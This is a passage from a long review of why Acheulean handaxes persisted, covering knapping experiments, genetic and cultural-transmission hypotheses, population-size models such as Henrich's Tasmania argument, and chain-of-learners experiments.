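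Living apes differ from hominins in anatomy as well as culture. Key notes that a chimpanzee's short thumb gives it an inefficient precision grip, which may help explain why chimpanzees never took up flaked stone. A low count for chimpanzee tools may partly reflect their hands. The right comparison would be with a *Homo erectus* raised without a toolmaking tradition, which no experiment can provide.

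The sample also has problems. A hundred sites over 3.3 million years is about one for every 33,000 years, and periods with more sampled sites are more likely to yield an unusually complex tool. Paige and Perreault relied on published descriptions, which do not always use the same terms. The Jaljulia team, for example, suspect that some of the differences in prepared cores between sites come from what each research group chooses to include.

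Vaesen and Houkes's general doubts about trends in complexity also apply here. They found that family trees of technologies did not measure complexity directly, and that the sequences that did, including one for early stone tools, failed their criteria in other ways. Dated step counts do not show whether the makers of a ten-step tool had learned from the makers of a seven-step one.

These objections affect the date of 600,000 years ago more than the overall pattern. A baseline one or two steps higher or lower would change when hominins passed it, but the most complex recent tools would still be far above it. The early part of the record is harder to interpret, because a four-step technique has the same count whether one inventive individual devised it or several each added a step. Paige and Perreault can therefore say when accumulation had gone beyond what their novices and apes achieved,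 but not when it began.

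## Knapping experiments on whether handaxes had to be copied

The meaning of a long stasis in stone tools depends on how each maker learned the craft. If any *Homo erectus* with suitable stone and something to cut could have worked out a handaxe alone, each generation would have started afresh and got about as far as the last, and the stasis would show the limit of what one individual could invent. If nobody could have made a handaxe without copying someone else's technique, then hominins were already passing that technique on faithfully, and did so for tens of thousands of generations, but seldom improved it.

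Both sides in this dispute accept that young hominins learned something from older ones, such as where to find good stone. They disagree about whether the young also had to copy toolmaking techniques. Researchers have tested this with human volunteers and captive apes, mostly by studying how they make simple flakes, which are much easier to make than handaxes.

### Flaking stone without a model

Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested 28 adults in south-western Germany, each alone for four hours. Each had a painted glass hemisphere, a river cobble, a block of granite and a box with a reward inside. A rope held the box shut. The experimenters told participants to get the reward with the materials in the room, but never mentioned cutting or stone tools. A questionnaire afterwards showed that 25 of the 28 had never seen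 or tried knapping. Most of those 25 had seen stone tools, but two had never heard of them.

All 25 participants tried at least one of four techniques that archaeologists attribute to early toolmakers: holding the glass in one hand and striking it with the cobble, knocking the glass against the granite, resting it on a hard surface and hitting it from above, or throwing one object at another. Without further help, 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it on the rope. They usually tried about a dozen other things first, such as pounding the rope or untwisting its fibres. The two who had never heard of stone tools made their first cutting edges after 21 and 23 minutes.

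The angles at the striking end of the flakes were within the Oldowan range, but the volunteers struck closer to the edge of the core than Oldowan knappers usually did. Snyder and colleagues accept that novices' flakes differ from experts'. The glass hemispheres made the task easier because they broke predictably and already had good edges to strike, whereas the toolmakers at Namorotukunan had to find suitable stone and judge its angles themselves.

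Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that modern adults do not need to copy know-how to make a sharp flake. It does not show that Oldowan toolmakers each invented the technique, since people often learn from others what they could have worked out alone. Snyder's team suggest that hominins learned from each other which stones to use and where to find carcasses, and that this made individuals more likely to reinvent flaking.

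Other researchers had given apes a similar box. According to *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, chimpanzees that people had not trained or raised neither made nor used such tools. Snyder's team report that untrained orangutans, which are more distantly related to us, struck stone against a fixed surface but used none of the other techniques. Some bonobos have learned to knap modestly well after extensive training. Flaking is therefore probably close to the limit of what an ape can invent, and a hominin with better hands and somewhat better planning might have invented it alone.

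### Teaching people to strike flakes

Even if people can invent flaking, teaching may help them do it better. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested this with 184 students at the University of St Andrews. A trained knapper taught the first student in each chain, and each student then taught the next, in chains of up to five or ten. Each student had five minutes to learn and up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one piece of flint. The researchers paid students according to how well they did and, where teaching was allowed, how well their pupils did.

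The table gives the estimated results for the first student in a chain. All the students had their own stones to practise with, and each row adds to the help in the row above.

| Help from the tutor | Students | Usable flakes | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes to look at | 37 | 16 | 3% |
| A chance to watch the tutor work | 34 | 18 | 4% |
| Slower demonstrations and help with grip | 38 | 20 | 6% |
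| Gestures | 37 | 22 | 7% |
| Speech | 38 | 25 | 10% |

Watching alone did not clearly improve students' knapping, but speech helped a great deal. By the fifth student, though, performance in the taught chains had dropped to about the level of students who had only seen flakes. Students in the speaking chains kept telling each other to strike near the edge, but soon stopped passing on correct advice about the angle.

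Morgan and colleagues suggest that Oldowan toolmakers learned mainly by watching, so they lost improvements faster than they could spread them. They think Acheulean toolmakers needed at least simple teaching, and perhaps a rudimentary language. But the students who had only seen flakes still made about 16 usable ones each, and their performance did not decline along the chain of learners. Snyder's team reasonably conclude that teaching speeds up learning but is not necessary for it.

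Five minutes is also far too short to represent a childhood among toolmakers. Morgan's team accept that the groups might have converged with longer practice, though they expect the differences to widen at first. They also think that practising between lessons would have made the benefit of teaching last longer. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the benefit of a brief lesson fades, but not how much of a fully learned craft one generation passes to the next.

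Other experiments have found less difference between speech and gesture. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, novices who could only imitate struggled to strike successful blows, while those taught by gesture and those taught by speech did not clearly differ in technical ability. Morgan's team also describe an earlier experiment in which novices learned to flake stone on both faces, as handaxe makers did. Their tools were similar in shape and quality whether or not the teaching included speech, but novices taught with speech followed the instructor's technique more closely. If learners can reach the same shape in different ways, the shape of an excavated handaxe is weak evidence of how its maker learned.

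### How long a handaxe takes to learn

Making a handaxe requires much more accurate blows than making a simple flake. *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills* measured the platform of each flake, the small part of the core's edge that the hammer hits and that comes away with the flake. The typical platform was 38 square millimetres when knappers made handaxes and 160 when they flaked a simpler disc-shaped core. A knapper who misses such a small target may ruin the handaxe.

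In one project, described in *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making*, volunteers trained for about 80 hours to make Late Acheulean handaxes. An instructor with ten years' experience taught them to choose tools, keep the right angles, deal with flaws in the stone and correct mistakes. The researchers scored a handaxe by each volunteer after every ten hours. *Emergence of perceptuomotor relationships during paleolithic stone toolmaking learning* reports that the trainees' handaxes improved quickly at first and then levelled off. The trainees also learned to hit closer to where they aimed.

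Learners may understand knapping before they can physically control it. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* cites a study in which trainees averaged 167 hours of practice over 22 months. By the end they clearly understood the task better, but there was little evidence that their physical control had improved. This can be consistent with the gain in accuracy, because hitting a chosen point is only part of controlling how stone breaks.

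There is no agreed number of hours a novice needs to learn to make a good handaxe, because it depends on the learner and the standard. These studies cannot show that copying is necessary, because all the learners had teachers. In *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, for example, the instructors used whatever teaching methods they liked to make six archaeology students as skilled as possible. Testing whether copying is necessary would require a comparison group that practised for hundreds of hours without seeing a handaxe made.

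### The case for copying

Archaeologists who think handaxe makers copied one another rely mainly on evidence from the tools themselves. Shipton and two colleagues studied Isampur, an Acheulean quarry in India. According to Morgan's team, they concluded that different makers used such consistent methods that they must at least have imitated each other's movements. Shipton has also argued that handaxes are hard to invent but easy to imitate, and that making the same forms in different kinds of rock required accurate copying.

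Thomas Wynn argues that if neither the tool's use, nor the stone, nor the method of flaking dictated the handaxe shape, one maker must have got the idea of it from another. Stephen Lycett has analysed changes in handaxes with models from population genetics, treating the shapes as variants that makers inherited culturally. John Gowlett also regards handaxes as cultural, but thinks makers followed a set of instructions rather than a fixed mental picture. In his view, a learner might need to copy only a few rules about proportion and procedure, and the rest of the shape would follow.

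We would expect handaxes to be consistent if their makers copied each other, but individuals might also converge because stone allows only a few good ways to thin a large piece. Ferar, Moos and colleagues (2026), in *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission*, cite a recent study of early handaxes from Gona in Ethiopia which suggests that their makers did not aim for a particular shape. They may only have wanted a large tool that was comfortable to hold and had a long, lasting edge. This explanation would undermine Wynn's argument for the earliest handaxes, but it is less convincing for later ones, whose makers often matched the two faces closely.

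Another argument for copying is that knapping is dangerous, since flying flakes and sharp edges can injure hands and eyes. Lycett and others have argued that novices would have hurt themselves less if they learned from skilled knappers. Tennie and colleagues (2025) reply that the benefits of copying do not show that early hominins could copy. They also doubt that the injuries were serious enough to matter much. In a survey of modern knappers, nearly everyone had been injured at some point, but very few injuries were life-threatening.

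About 87 per cent of those knappers wore eye protection and 57 per cent wore gloves, so the survey probably understates the danger to hominins. But no one has published measurements of whether novices who copy injure themselves less than novices who practise alone. Tennie's team point out that a beginner can also reduce the danger by using an anvil or throwing the stone, and that imitating an expert's difficult movements might be more dangerous than doing what comes naturally. They find the arguments from lost time and wasted stone similarly weak. Their case against inferring copying from danger is persuasive, but it does not show that hominins learned without copying.

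### Directing an expert's hands

A beginner is unlikely to learn to thin a handaxe in an afternoon, so Ferar and colleagues separated the planning from the physical skill, using a method that the archaeologist Mark Moore had proposed as a thought experiment. A volunteer who had never seen knapping looked at a target shape and a block of material, and the experimenter then hid the target. The volunteer outlined a piece to remove, and an expert knapper knocked it off if she was at least 90 per cent sure she could remove it as a single flake. They repeated this until the volunteer could get no closer to the target.

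To check that the expert was not doing the planning, the researchers first used 12 invented shapes that she had not seen. Four volunteers completed 45 attempts in glass. Two people then independently matched each result to the target it most resembled. One chose the intended target for 27 of the attempts and the other for 26, whereas chance would give about four.

Two other volunteers then tried to make flint and basalt copies of a smooth plastic model of a handaxe. Three archaeologists who did not know the purpose of the experiment judged the results. All three accepted one of the five attempts as a handaxe, and one archaeologist also accepted a second. On a scale from 1 to 9, the more successful piece scored an average of 2.7 for similarity to the model. Handaxes that expert knappers made from the same model averaged 7.5.

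This shows that some modern people can plan how to shape a crude handaxe without having seen it done. However, the volunteers saw the finished shape before they began, and an expert struck every blow. A hominin inventing the handaxe alone would have had to think of the tool and acquire the skill to make it, which takes modern trainees many hours.

The expert also knew that this target was a handaxe, and Ferar's team accept that she may have helped unconsciously. They suggest putting the volunteer and the expert in separate rooms. They did not expect or get a thin, highly symmetrical handaxe of the Late Acheulean type, and they consider those later tools a better case for copying. The two sides therefore disagree most about early handaxes.

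### Birdsong and the genetic hypothesis

Handaxes may also have stayed the same because their form was at least partly under genetic control, as Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) proposed in *The acheulean handaxe*. Makers would have inherited a disposition towards certain routines, such as flaking both faces, working from the tip down and keeping the piece symmetrical, though no gene would have specified the whole tool. They would still have needed practice, and might have refined the details by watching others.

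Corbey's team compare handaxes to birdsong. A songbird that grows up in isolation sings only a simple song, and a young zebra finch needs several months of social learning to perfect its own. The result is a basic song shared by the whole species, with local and individual variations. They see a similar mix of uniformity and variation in handaxes. To show that inherited behaviour can be complex enough for handaxe making, they point to long-tailed tits, which build round nests from thousands of pieces of moss, lichen and spider's web with little or no learning from others.

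Handaxe-making could have started as a learned skill and become inherited through natural selection, a process known as the Baldwin effect. If handaxes were useful, individuals who learned to make them quickly would have left more descendants. Over many generations, the population would have needed less and less learning to make them.

The main argument for the hypothesis is that copying produces errors. Corbey and colleagues cite experiments in which people's copies of an object typically differed from the original by 3 to 5 per cent. If each copy is randomly 3 per cent larger or smaller than the one before, the size after 1,000 copies will typically differ from the original's by a factor of about two and a half. Yet handaxes remained recognisable for far longer than 1,000 generations, and one study found that their size varied less than would be expected from copying error.

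The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors. A maker whose handaxe was too heavy to hold would probably make the next one smaller, whatever the size of the one being copied. Corbey's team anticipate the objection that function kept handaxes stable, and answer that copying errors occur regardless of what a tool is for. Such errors do occur, but they only build up if people keep copying tools that work badly. Birdsong itself, which is learned, can stay stable for at least some decades, as in the house finches whose songs kept their form for 44 years.

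Corbey's team also argue that learned technology should adapt to local conditions, whereas handaxes changed little across very different climates. But a long cutting edge is useful in most places, so makers may have had little reason to change the design.

Their other geographical evidence comes from the Bose Basin in China, about 1,500 kilometres beyond the area where archaeologists had previously found handaxes. Corbey's team suggest that hominins there inherited the disposition to make handaxes but expressed it only when they had suitable stone. Shipton thinks that toolmakers in eastern Asia invented handaxes separately, from Oldowan techniques. If he is right, the Chinese handaxes do not require a genetic explanation, but they would weaken the claim that handaxes were very hard to invent, unless the invention took several generations.

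In 2018 the archaeologists Hosfield, Cole and McNabb replied to Corbey's team in the paper *Less of a bird's song than a hard rock ensemble*. They argue that makers imposed the shape deliberately and learned it from others. Shipton cites consistent regional differences in handaxes as evidence of social learning, although populations that lived far apart could also have differed genetically. The contrast between neighbouring layers at Melka Kunture is harder to explain genetically, because the methods differed greatly within one small area.

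None of this rules out partial genetic control. A hypothesis that allows for inheritance, learning and the effects of the stone fits both uniform and varied handaxes, so it is hard to test. Researchers have not identified any genes for the proposed routines. Studies of living people cannot settle the question either, because Corbey's team think genetic control had ended by the time later hominins made similar-looking tools in Europe.

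### Modern volunteers and *Homo erectus*

The participants in these experiments, like the novices in Paige and Perreault's baseline, had grown up with knives and other sharp tools. Some had also practised crafts that train the hands; the volunteers in the 80-hour training project listed 18, from beading to welding. Ferar's team accept that skills like these could have helped their volunteers indirectly. They suggest repeating the experiment with young children, who have had less time to learn from their culture.

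Modern people also have larger brains than *Homo erectus* and different hands, so *Homo erectus* may not have been able to work out alone what a modern adult can. *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills* estimates the minimum skill a technique requires, but cannot determine how much of that skill came from practice and how much from evolved ability.

The comparison can also underestimate hominins. A young *Homo erectus* may have handled stone from early childhood and needed sharp edges to eat, while Snyder's volunteers had four hours and needed sharp edges only to open a box.

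## Models and group experiments on how skill accumulates

Whether skill builds up depends on how much each generation adds, how much it keeps, and whether existing knowledge makes it easier to add more. A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how these factors interact.

Suppose each generation works out a fixed amount of skill, g, for itself and keeps a share, r, of the previous generation's skill. If r is zero, every generation starts from nothing and ends with g. If r is 0.9, the second generation has 1.9g and the third has 2.71g. But losses grow as total skill grows, and at 10g each generation loses as much as it adds. In general, total skill levels off at g/(1 − r).

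People who already know a lot may also find it easier to invent more. If each generation gains a further amount equal to c times the previous generation's stock, the stock settles at g/(1 − r − c) when r + c is below 1 and grows without limit when r + c is 1 or more.

| Share kept (r) | Extra gain per unit of stock (c) | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stays at g |
| 0.90 | 0 | Settles at 10g |
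| 0.99 | 0 | Settles at 100g |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | Settles at 20g |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Rises by g every generation, without limit |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | Eventually grows 2 per cent a generation, doubling every 35 generations |

If individuals are twice as inventive, each generation adds twice as much (g doubles) and the plateau is twice as high, but skill still levels off. Greater ability starts compound growth only if it also raises r or c, for example because cleverer learners copy better or see more uses for what they inherit. That may well happen, so the calculation does not rule out an important role for individual ability.

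Skill can also plateau when each generation copies the last. In a population that keeps 99 per cent of its skill each generation and has settled at 100g, members get 99 per cent of their skill from their predecessors and invent the rest, yet the level of skill stays the same from one generation to the next. The population reaches this plateau fairly quickly, getting 90 per cent of the way there in about 230 generations, or less than 6,000 years at 25 years per generation. That climb could easily fall between the dates of two excavated sites.

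### The first good copiers

The calculation takes r as given, but the ability to keep more has to evolve. Boyd and Richerson (1996) pointed out that social learning is common among animals, including species as different as rats, pigeons and octopuses, but cumulative cultural evolution is rare. Their models suggest that it is rare because the benefit of the mental capacities for accumulation is accumulated culture, which cannot exist while only a few individuals have those capacities.

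If an animal that can keep 99 per cent of what others know were born among animals that all start afresh, it could learn only g from them, an amount of skill it could have worked out alone. If every animal had its ability, their descendants would eventually have 100g, but natural selection cannot favour a trait for a benefit that would arrive many generations later. Meanwhile, a larger brain or a longer childhood has disadvantages from the start.

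In simulations reported in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions if social learning was already widespread at the start and transmission fidelity exceeded 85 per cent. When most individuals began by learning alone, which the researchers thought more plausible, fidelity had to be close to 100 per cent. These rough thresholds may be too high, because the researchers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning. Biologists call this pattern a fitness valley, in which intermediate forms do worse than those on either side, and the valley is shallower for species that already have more social learning.

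Chimpanzees should therefore reach cumulative improvement more easily than most animals, because their young watch others so much. If they have not reached it, the cause must be something other than a lack of social learning, perhaps that they don't learn harder techniques accurately enough.

A rise in individual inventiveness could have helped hominins begin to accumulate skills. *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) suggests that greater creativity may have been the first step towards human culture, because a population of creative individuals might hold enough information worth copying to favour the evolution of better transmission. In the illustration, a larger g makes neighbours more useful to copy. Individual ability could then have been essential for starting the process, even though it could not sustain growth by itself.

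### Keeping traits long enough to combine them

Researchers had often claimed that the ratchet effect needs high transmission fidelity, but Lewis and Laland were the first to test the claim formally, in 2012. In their model, a population can lose traits, invent entirely new ones, refine those it has, or combine two into a third. The model does not assume any major evolutionary change, so it allows for the possibility that better copying was enough to start accumulation.

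Small differences in copying fidelity greatly change how long a trait lasts. A trait with a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in each generation lasts ten generations on average, one with a 1 per cent chance lasts 100, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance lasts 1,000. When a trait lasts longer, more people can refine it, and it is more likely to exist at the same time as another trait that it could usefully combine with. Better retention therefore increases the number of improvements as well as preserving them. The first calculation leaves out this effect because it treats r and c as independent.

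The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of traits. Ten traits can form 45 different pairs, and 20 can form 190. Most pairs are useless, but the number of useful ones grows too. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models separate populations whose members invent on their own and sometimes migrate, which allows people to combine traits from two repertoires. Some combinations let the land support more people, and the larger population can then maintain more traits. As a result, small differences in population size have disproportionate effects on repertoire size.

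Enquist and colleagues wanted to explain why historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries grow exponentially. They found that transmission alone could not produce such growth. Culture also had to make people more creative, and c represents this effect in the illustration. With written numerals, for example, a mathematician of ordinary talent can make discoveries that a more gifted person without them would be unlikely to make.

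These counts are weaker evidence for compounding than they look. A growing number of poets would write a growing number of poems even if none was more creative than earlier poets, and recent works are more likely to survive. Vaesen and Houkes observe that researchers have tended to treat rising technological complexity as an established fact based on a few striking examples, such as smartphones and space shuttles. The claim that the rise is exponential is stronger still, and a model that reproduces such a rise may be explaining something that happened only in some fields and periods. Growth can also slow itself down, because the more there is to know, the longer a novice must study before adding anything.

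### How population size could set a limit

The number of people who learn from one another could also determine whether they keep a skill. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this with three quantities:

- N is the number of people in the pool of learners, all of whom try to copy its most skilled member.
- α (alpha) is how far the most common result of copying falls below the skill of the person copied.
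- β (beta) is how widely the results of copying vary.

Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation then follows in four steps:

1. With skills distributed in this way, the best of N people exceeds the average by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If β is 1, the best of 100 people is 4.6 units above the average, and the best of 1,000 is 6.9 units above it.
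2. If everyone copied that person perfectly, the average would rise by this amount in one generation.
3. Copying is imperfect, and the most common result is α below the person copied. The long upper tail makes the average result slightly better than the most common one, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears in the formula for the average of a Gumbel distribution.
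4. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives: mean change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill rises if the population is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), where e is about 2.718, and falls if it is smaller. The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Number of learners needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 83 |
| 7 | About 616 |
| 9 | About 4,550 |
| 11 | About 33,600 |

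Each one-point increase in a skill's difficulty ratio multiplies the number of people needed to sustain it by 2.7, so extra people help less and less. Increasing the pool from 800 people to 4,000 raises the highest ratio the population can sustain only from about 7.3 to about 8.9.

Less obviously, variation among copies helps. If all learners make the same mistake, β is small and nobody improves on the original. If their attempts differ widely, at least one is likely to be better, and everyone can copy that one next time. Skill can therefore improve in the model without perfect copying, which has zero chance of occurring.

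The model also implies that a population can repeatedly lose a hard technique that its members are able to invent. A gifted person may rediscover it, but if the population is too small, the next generation's best copy will probably be worse and the technique will fade again. Henrich notes that such inventions might never appear in the archaeological record.

In the equation, the skill of a large enough population rises by the same amount every generation, without limit. To get a plateau, one has to assume that a skill becomes harder to copy as it improves, so that α/β increases until gains and losses cancel out. A larger population would then plateau at a higher level of skill.

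### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools became rarer in Tasmania over several thousand years and disappeared about 3,500 years ago, but stone tools became slightly finer.

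From an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich calculated that about 800 people could learn any one skill, assuming that men and women practised different skills and excluding children and the old. According to the equation, 800 people would slowly improve a skill with a ratio of 7 and gradually lose one with a ratio of 9, so isolation could have led to better simple tools and the loss of complex ones. Henrich rejected climate as the explanation because foragers in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had much more elaborate equipment. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, and had kept in contact with people on the South American mainland.

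Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make. This is a serious objection because the model predicts that a shrinking population will lose its hardest skills first.

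The evidence that Tasmanians gave up fishing is also uncertain. Henrich mentions an argument that the fish bones at one important site came from the stomachs of butchered seals. He replies that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished as if they had stopped. But if they never had fishing nets, they couldn't have lost them, and the evidence for decline would be weaker.

Vaesen and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that the effect of population size depends on whom people copy. In their simulations, population size made no difference to skill if learners copied only their parents or followed the majority, and it mattered only within a certain range if they copied people at random. Several ethnographic studies suggest that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues add that people can make up for the loss of a gifted teacher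 by practising more, which the model does not allow for.

The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich treats skills as complex when they are hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which concerns how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. With this definition, they found that population size played a much more limited role.

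Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the ethnographic studies support learning in two stages, in which children learn first from their parents, then update what they know if they see someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich had already considered a mixture in his original paper, where learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole equation by p, so change is slower but the population needed stays the same.

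That formula gives no change when p is zero, so it assumes that copying from parents loses no skill. If all copying is equally lossy instead, skill can still rise, provided that those who copy the best person are numerous enough to pass the threshold on their own. For a ratio of 7, the population needed is then about 1,230 if half of the learners copy the best person, and about 12,300 if one in 20 does. The defence therefore depends on a fair share of learners seeking out the most skilled.

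Comparisons of living societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex toolkits, and only two supported population size. Four found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. The prediction fits food producers better than foragers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations across 40 farming and herding groups. But larger societies also have more specialists, who get more practice at one craft, which could produce the same correlation without Henrich's mechanism.

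Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. They are right about what the model predicts, but unless researchers measure contact independently, this objection could be used to explain away almost any negative result. Population size can matter in theory, but the evidence does not show that it usually determined how complex foragers' tools were.

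### Chains of volunteers

Experimenters can watch skill accumulate over several artificial generations by having volunteers work on a task in turn and pass on their results. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review by Maxime Derex and colleagues, describes chains of volunteers who passed on paper aeroplanes, baskets and solutions to puzzles. Performance was more likely to improve when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected.

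Larger groups do not always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), participants learned from one, two or four earlier makers of paper planes. Planes flew further over the generations only when participants learned from a single maker. Those with more makers to learn from had access to better planes but did not use them, perhaps because they had too much to remember. The chains with one maker improved about as much as people who practised alone. Improvement over a chain may therefore reflect only the number of attempts, and experiments without a comparison group of lone learners cannot rule this out.

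The best-known of these experiments tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it. In 2019, Derex and another group of colleagues gave chains of volunteers a wheel with adjustable weights on its spokes. Each volunteer tried to make it roll down a track faster, then passed on what they had tried. The wheels got faster over the generations, but the volunteers' understanding of why did not improve. Volunteers who also received a theory from their predecessor tended to explore only the adjustments that fit the theory.

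François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021, and this time understanding improved along with speed. They concluded that reasoning about how things work is important for technological culture. Both results could be right. People can pick the faster of two wheels without knowing any physics, so a chain can improve without understanding, but people who reason about the wheel may still choose better adjustments to try. The original result shows that growing understanding is not necessary for this kind of improvement, but reasoning may still have contributed, because the volunteers were adults who already knew a good deal about wheels and weights.

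Improvement over generations can occur without sophisticated communication or reasoning. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* describes a simulation of travellers like the homing pigeons in Sasaki and Biro's experiment. The simulated routes improved as naive travellers replaced experienced ones.

Instructions without an explanation are easy to learn and work well enough in a stable setting, but understanding is probably more valuable when conditions change. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), chains of volunteers played a fishing game and passed on messages about how to do well. Where the relation between bait and fish stayed the same, the messages mostly named the bait to use. Where it changed, volunteers came to pass on which fish to aim for, and this remained useful when the old bait stopped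 working. But many also passed on outdated advice about bait, and only the chains in the stable setting improved over six generations.

### When an appealing idea stops improvement

Copying successful people may not lead to improvement if everyone is attracted to the same inferior idea. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 points, yellow 6 and red 10. Participants did not know that the yield depended only on luck and on how many plants received at least one nutrient of any colour. The best solution was therefore to give each plant one blue nutrient.

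Each of 40 chains had four generations of three people. Everyone had six attempts and then wrote advice for the next generation. Members of that generation saw the advice and final scores of all three predecessors and chose one to learn from. The only difference between conditions was that the plants were all grey in half of the chains and coloured in the other half.

In the grey chains, scores rose by about 17 points per generation and people increasingly used the cheap blue nutrients. Scores did not change significantly in the coloured chains, where many participants matched nutrients to the flowers' colours, giving red to a red flower and a mixture of blue and red to a purple one. This cost about five times as much as the best solution and worked no better.

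Participants in the coloured chains chose the highest-scoring predecessor 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent in the grey chains. But they tried fewer different solutions, and their predecessors' advice was more alike. In Henrich's terms, a shared intuition had made β small, so participants had less variation to select from. Selective copying was still important, because performance did not improve significantly in either condition in an earlier version of the experiment that did not show people their predecessors' scores.

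Chance probably helped the matching strategy persist. Under the scoring rule, full matching would average about 694 points and the best solution 774, but chance could raise or lower the score for a fully fed field by up to 180 points. The grey chains were subject to the same chance variation and still improved, so chance alone does not explain the failure. But it made a mistaken idea hard to detect, as it may for people judging a folk remedy or a hunting charm.

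### Open-ended culture

All of these tasks have a best answer. The wheel has a fastest setting, and no one can do better than nine blue nutrients except by luck. Chain experiments therefore show how people approach a fixed limit, but they offer little evidence about why human societies keep finding new things to improve.

Morgan and Feldman, who found cumulative change and faithful transmission in other species too, think this is the more important question. They compared human culture with animal traditions and with some biological inheritance outside the DNA sequence, such as changes in gene activity that parents pass to their offspring. They suspect that human culture is open-ended because people can plan by dividing a goal into subgoals, and those into further subgoals, so there is always another sequence of actions to try.

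Their proposal is about how c changes as the stock of knowledge grows. When a pigeon shortens its route, the next bird has less distance left to save, and near the straight line the gains shrink to almost nothing however faithfully the birds follow one another. In an open-ended culture, an improvement can create something else to improve, as the motor car created a need for better tyres, so gains need not stop.

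Cumulative change and fidelity can still be important even though other species have them, because a cause can be necessary without being unique. Long sequences of subgoals are especially vulnerable to copying errors. If learners have a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, they copy a 20-step procedure intact 82 per cent of the time, but if the chance is 90 per cent, they do so only 12 per cent of the time. Even a species with an unlimited capacity to invent such procedures would lose most of them if its members copied poorly.

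## Explanations of the handaxe's long persistence compared

Archaeologists have proposed at least seven reasons why hominins went on making handaxes for about a million and a half years. All of them can explain why the tool changed so little. It is harder to explain why hominins sometimes invented a more advanced technique during that time and then, apparently, gave it up.

### A technique that came and went

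The best-described case comes from Canteen Kopje, on the Vaal River in South Africa. Knappers there shaped andesite, a volcanic rock, into blocks called Victoria West cores, which had a flat upper face and a deep, arched lower one. They then struck a single large flake from the upper face. Li, Kuman and colleagues scanned 30 of these cores for *The Victoria West* (2017). The lower face was on average three times as deep as the upper, and a typical core had about 24 scars from the shaping. In almost every successful core, the final blow came from the same side. The flakes were about as big as the handaxes at the site, and Li's team think knappers finished them as handaxes and cleavers, which are similar tools with a broad cutting end.

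These cores are between 1.1 million and 800,000 years old, if a comparison with a dated site nearby is right. They make up 30 of the 367 cores in their layer. The deepest layer has only simple cores, and the one above it has cores that knappers worked more systematically but without planning a final flake. That order looks like accumulation in one place, but we cannot tell whether the later knappers learned from the earlier ones, because the river laid down these deposits over an unknown time.

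Hopkinson, Nowell and White (2013), in *Life Histories, Metapopulation Ecology, and Innovation in the Acheulian*, list other early cases. Knappers at Isampur in India prepared giant cores, probably about 1.2 million years ago. Knappers at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel used several such methods between 760,000 and 660,000 years ago. The Victoria West method also appears near Casablanca in Morocco, but only from about 430,000 years ago and with a different history. Hopkinson, Nowell and White conclude that knappers repeatedly elaborated on what they already knew, but that none of these elaborations became a lasting tradition.

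It is hard to judge how long the use of prepared cores lasted. Victoria West cores from several South African sites date to between about 1.1 million and 780,000 years ago. One tradition may have continued for 300,000 years, people may have reinvented the method several times, or all the sites may belong to a much shorter period that current dating is too imprecise to identify. It is safer to say that prepared cores did not spread and become dominant than that each episode of their use was brief.

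### Poor copying and good copying

If each maker had to reinvent the handaxe without copying know-how, prepared cores would disappear with their inventors and reappear wherever someone else had the same idea. This fits the scattered distribution of prepared cores.

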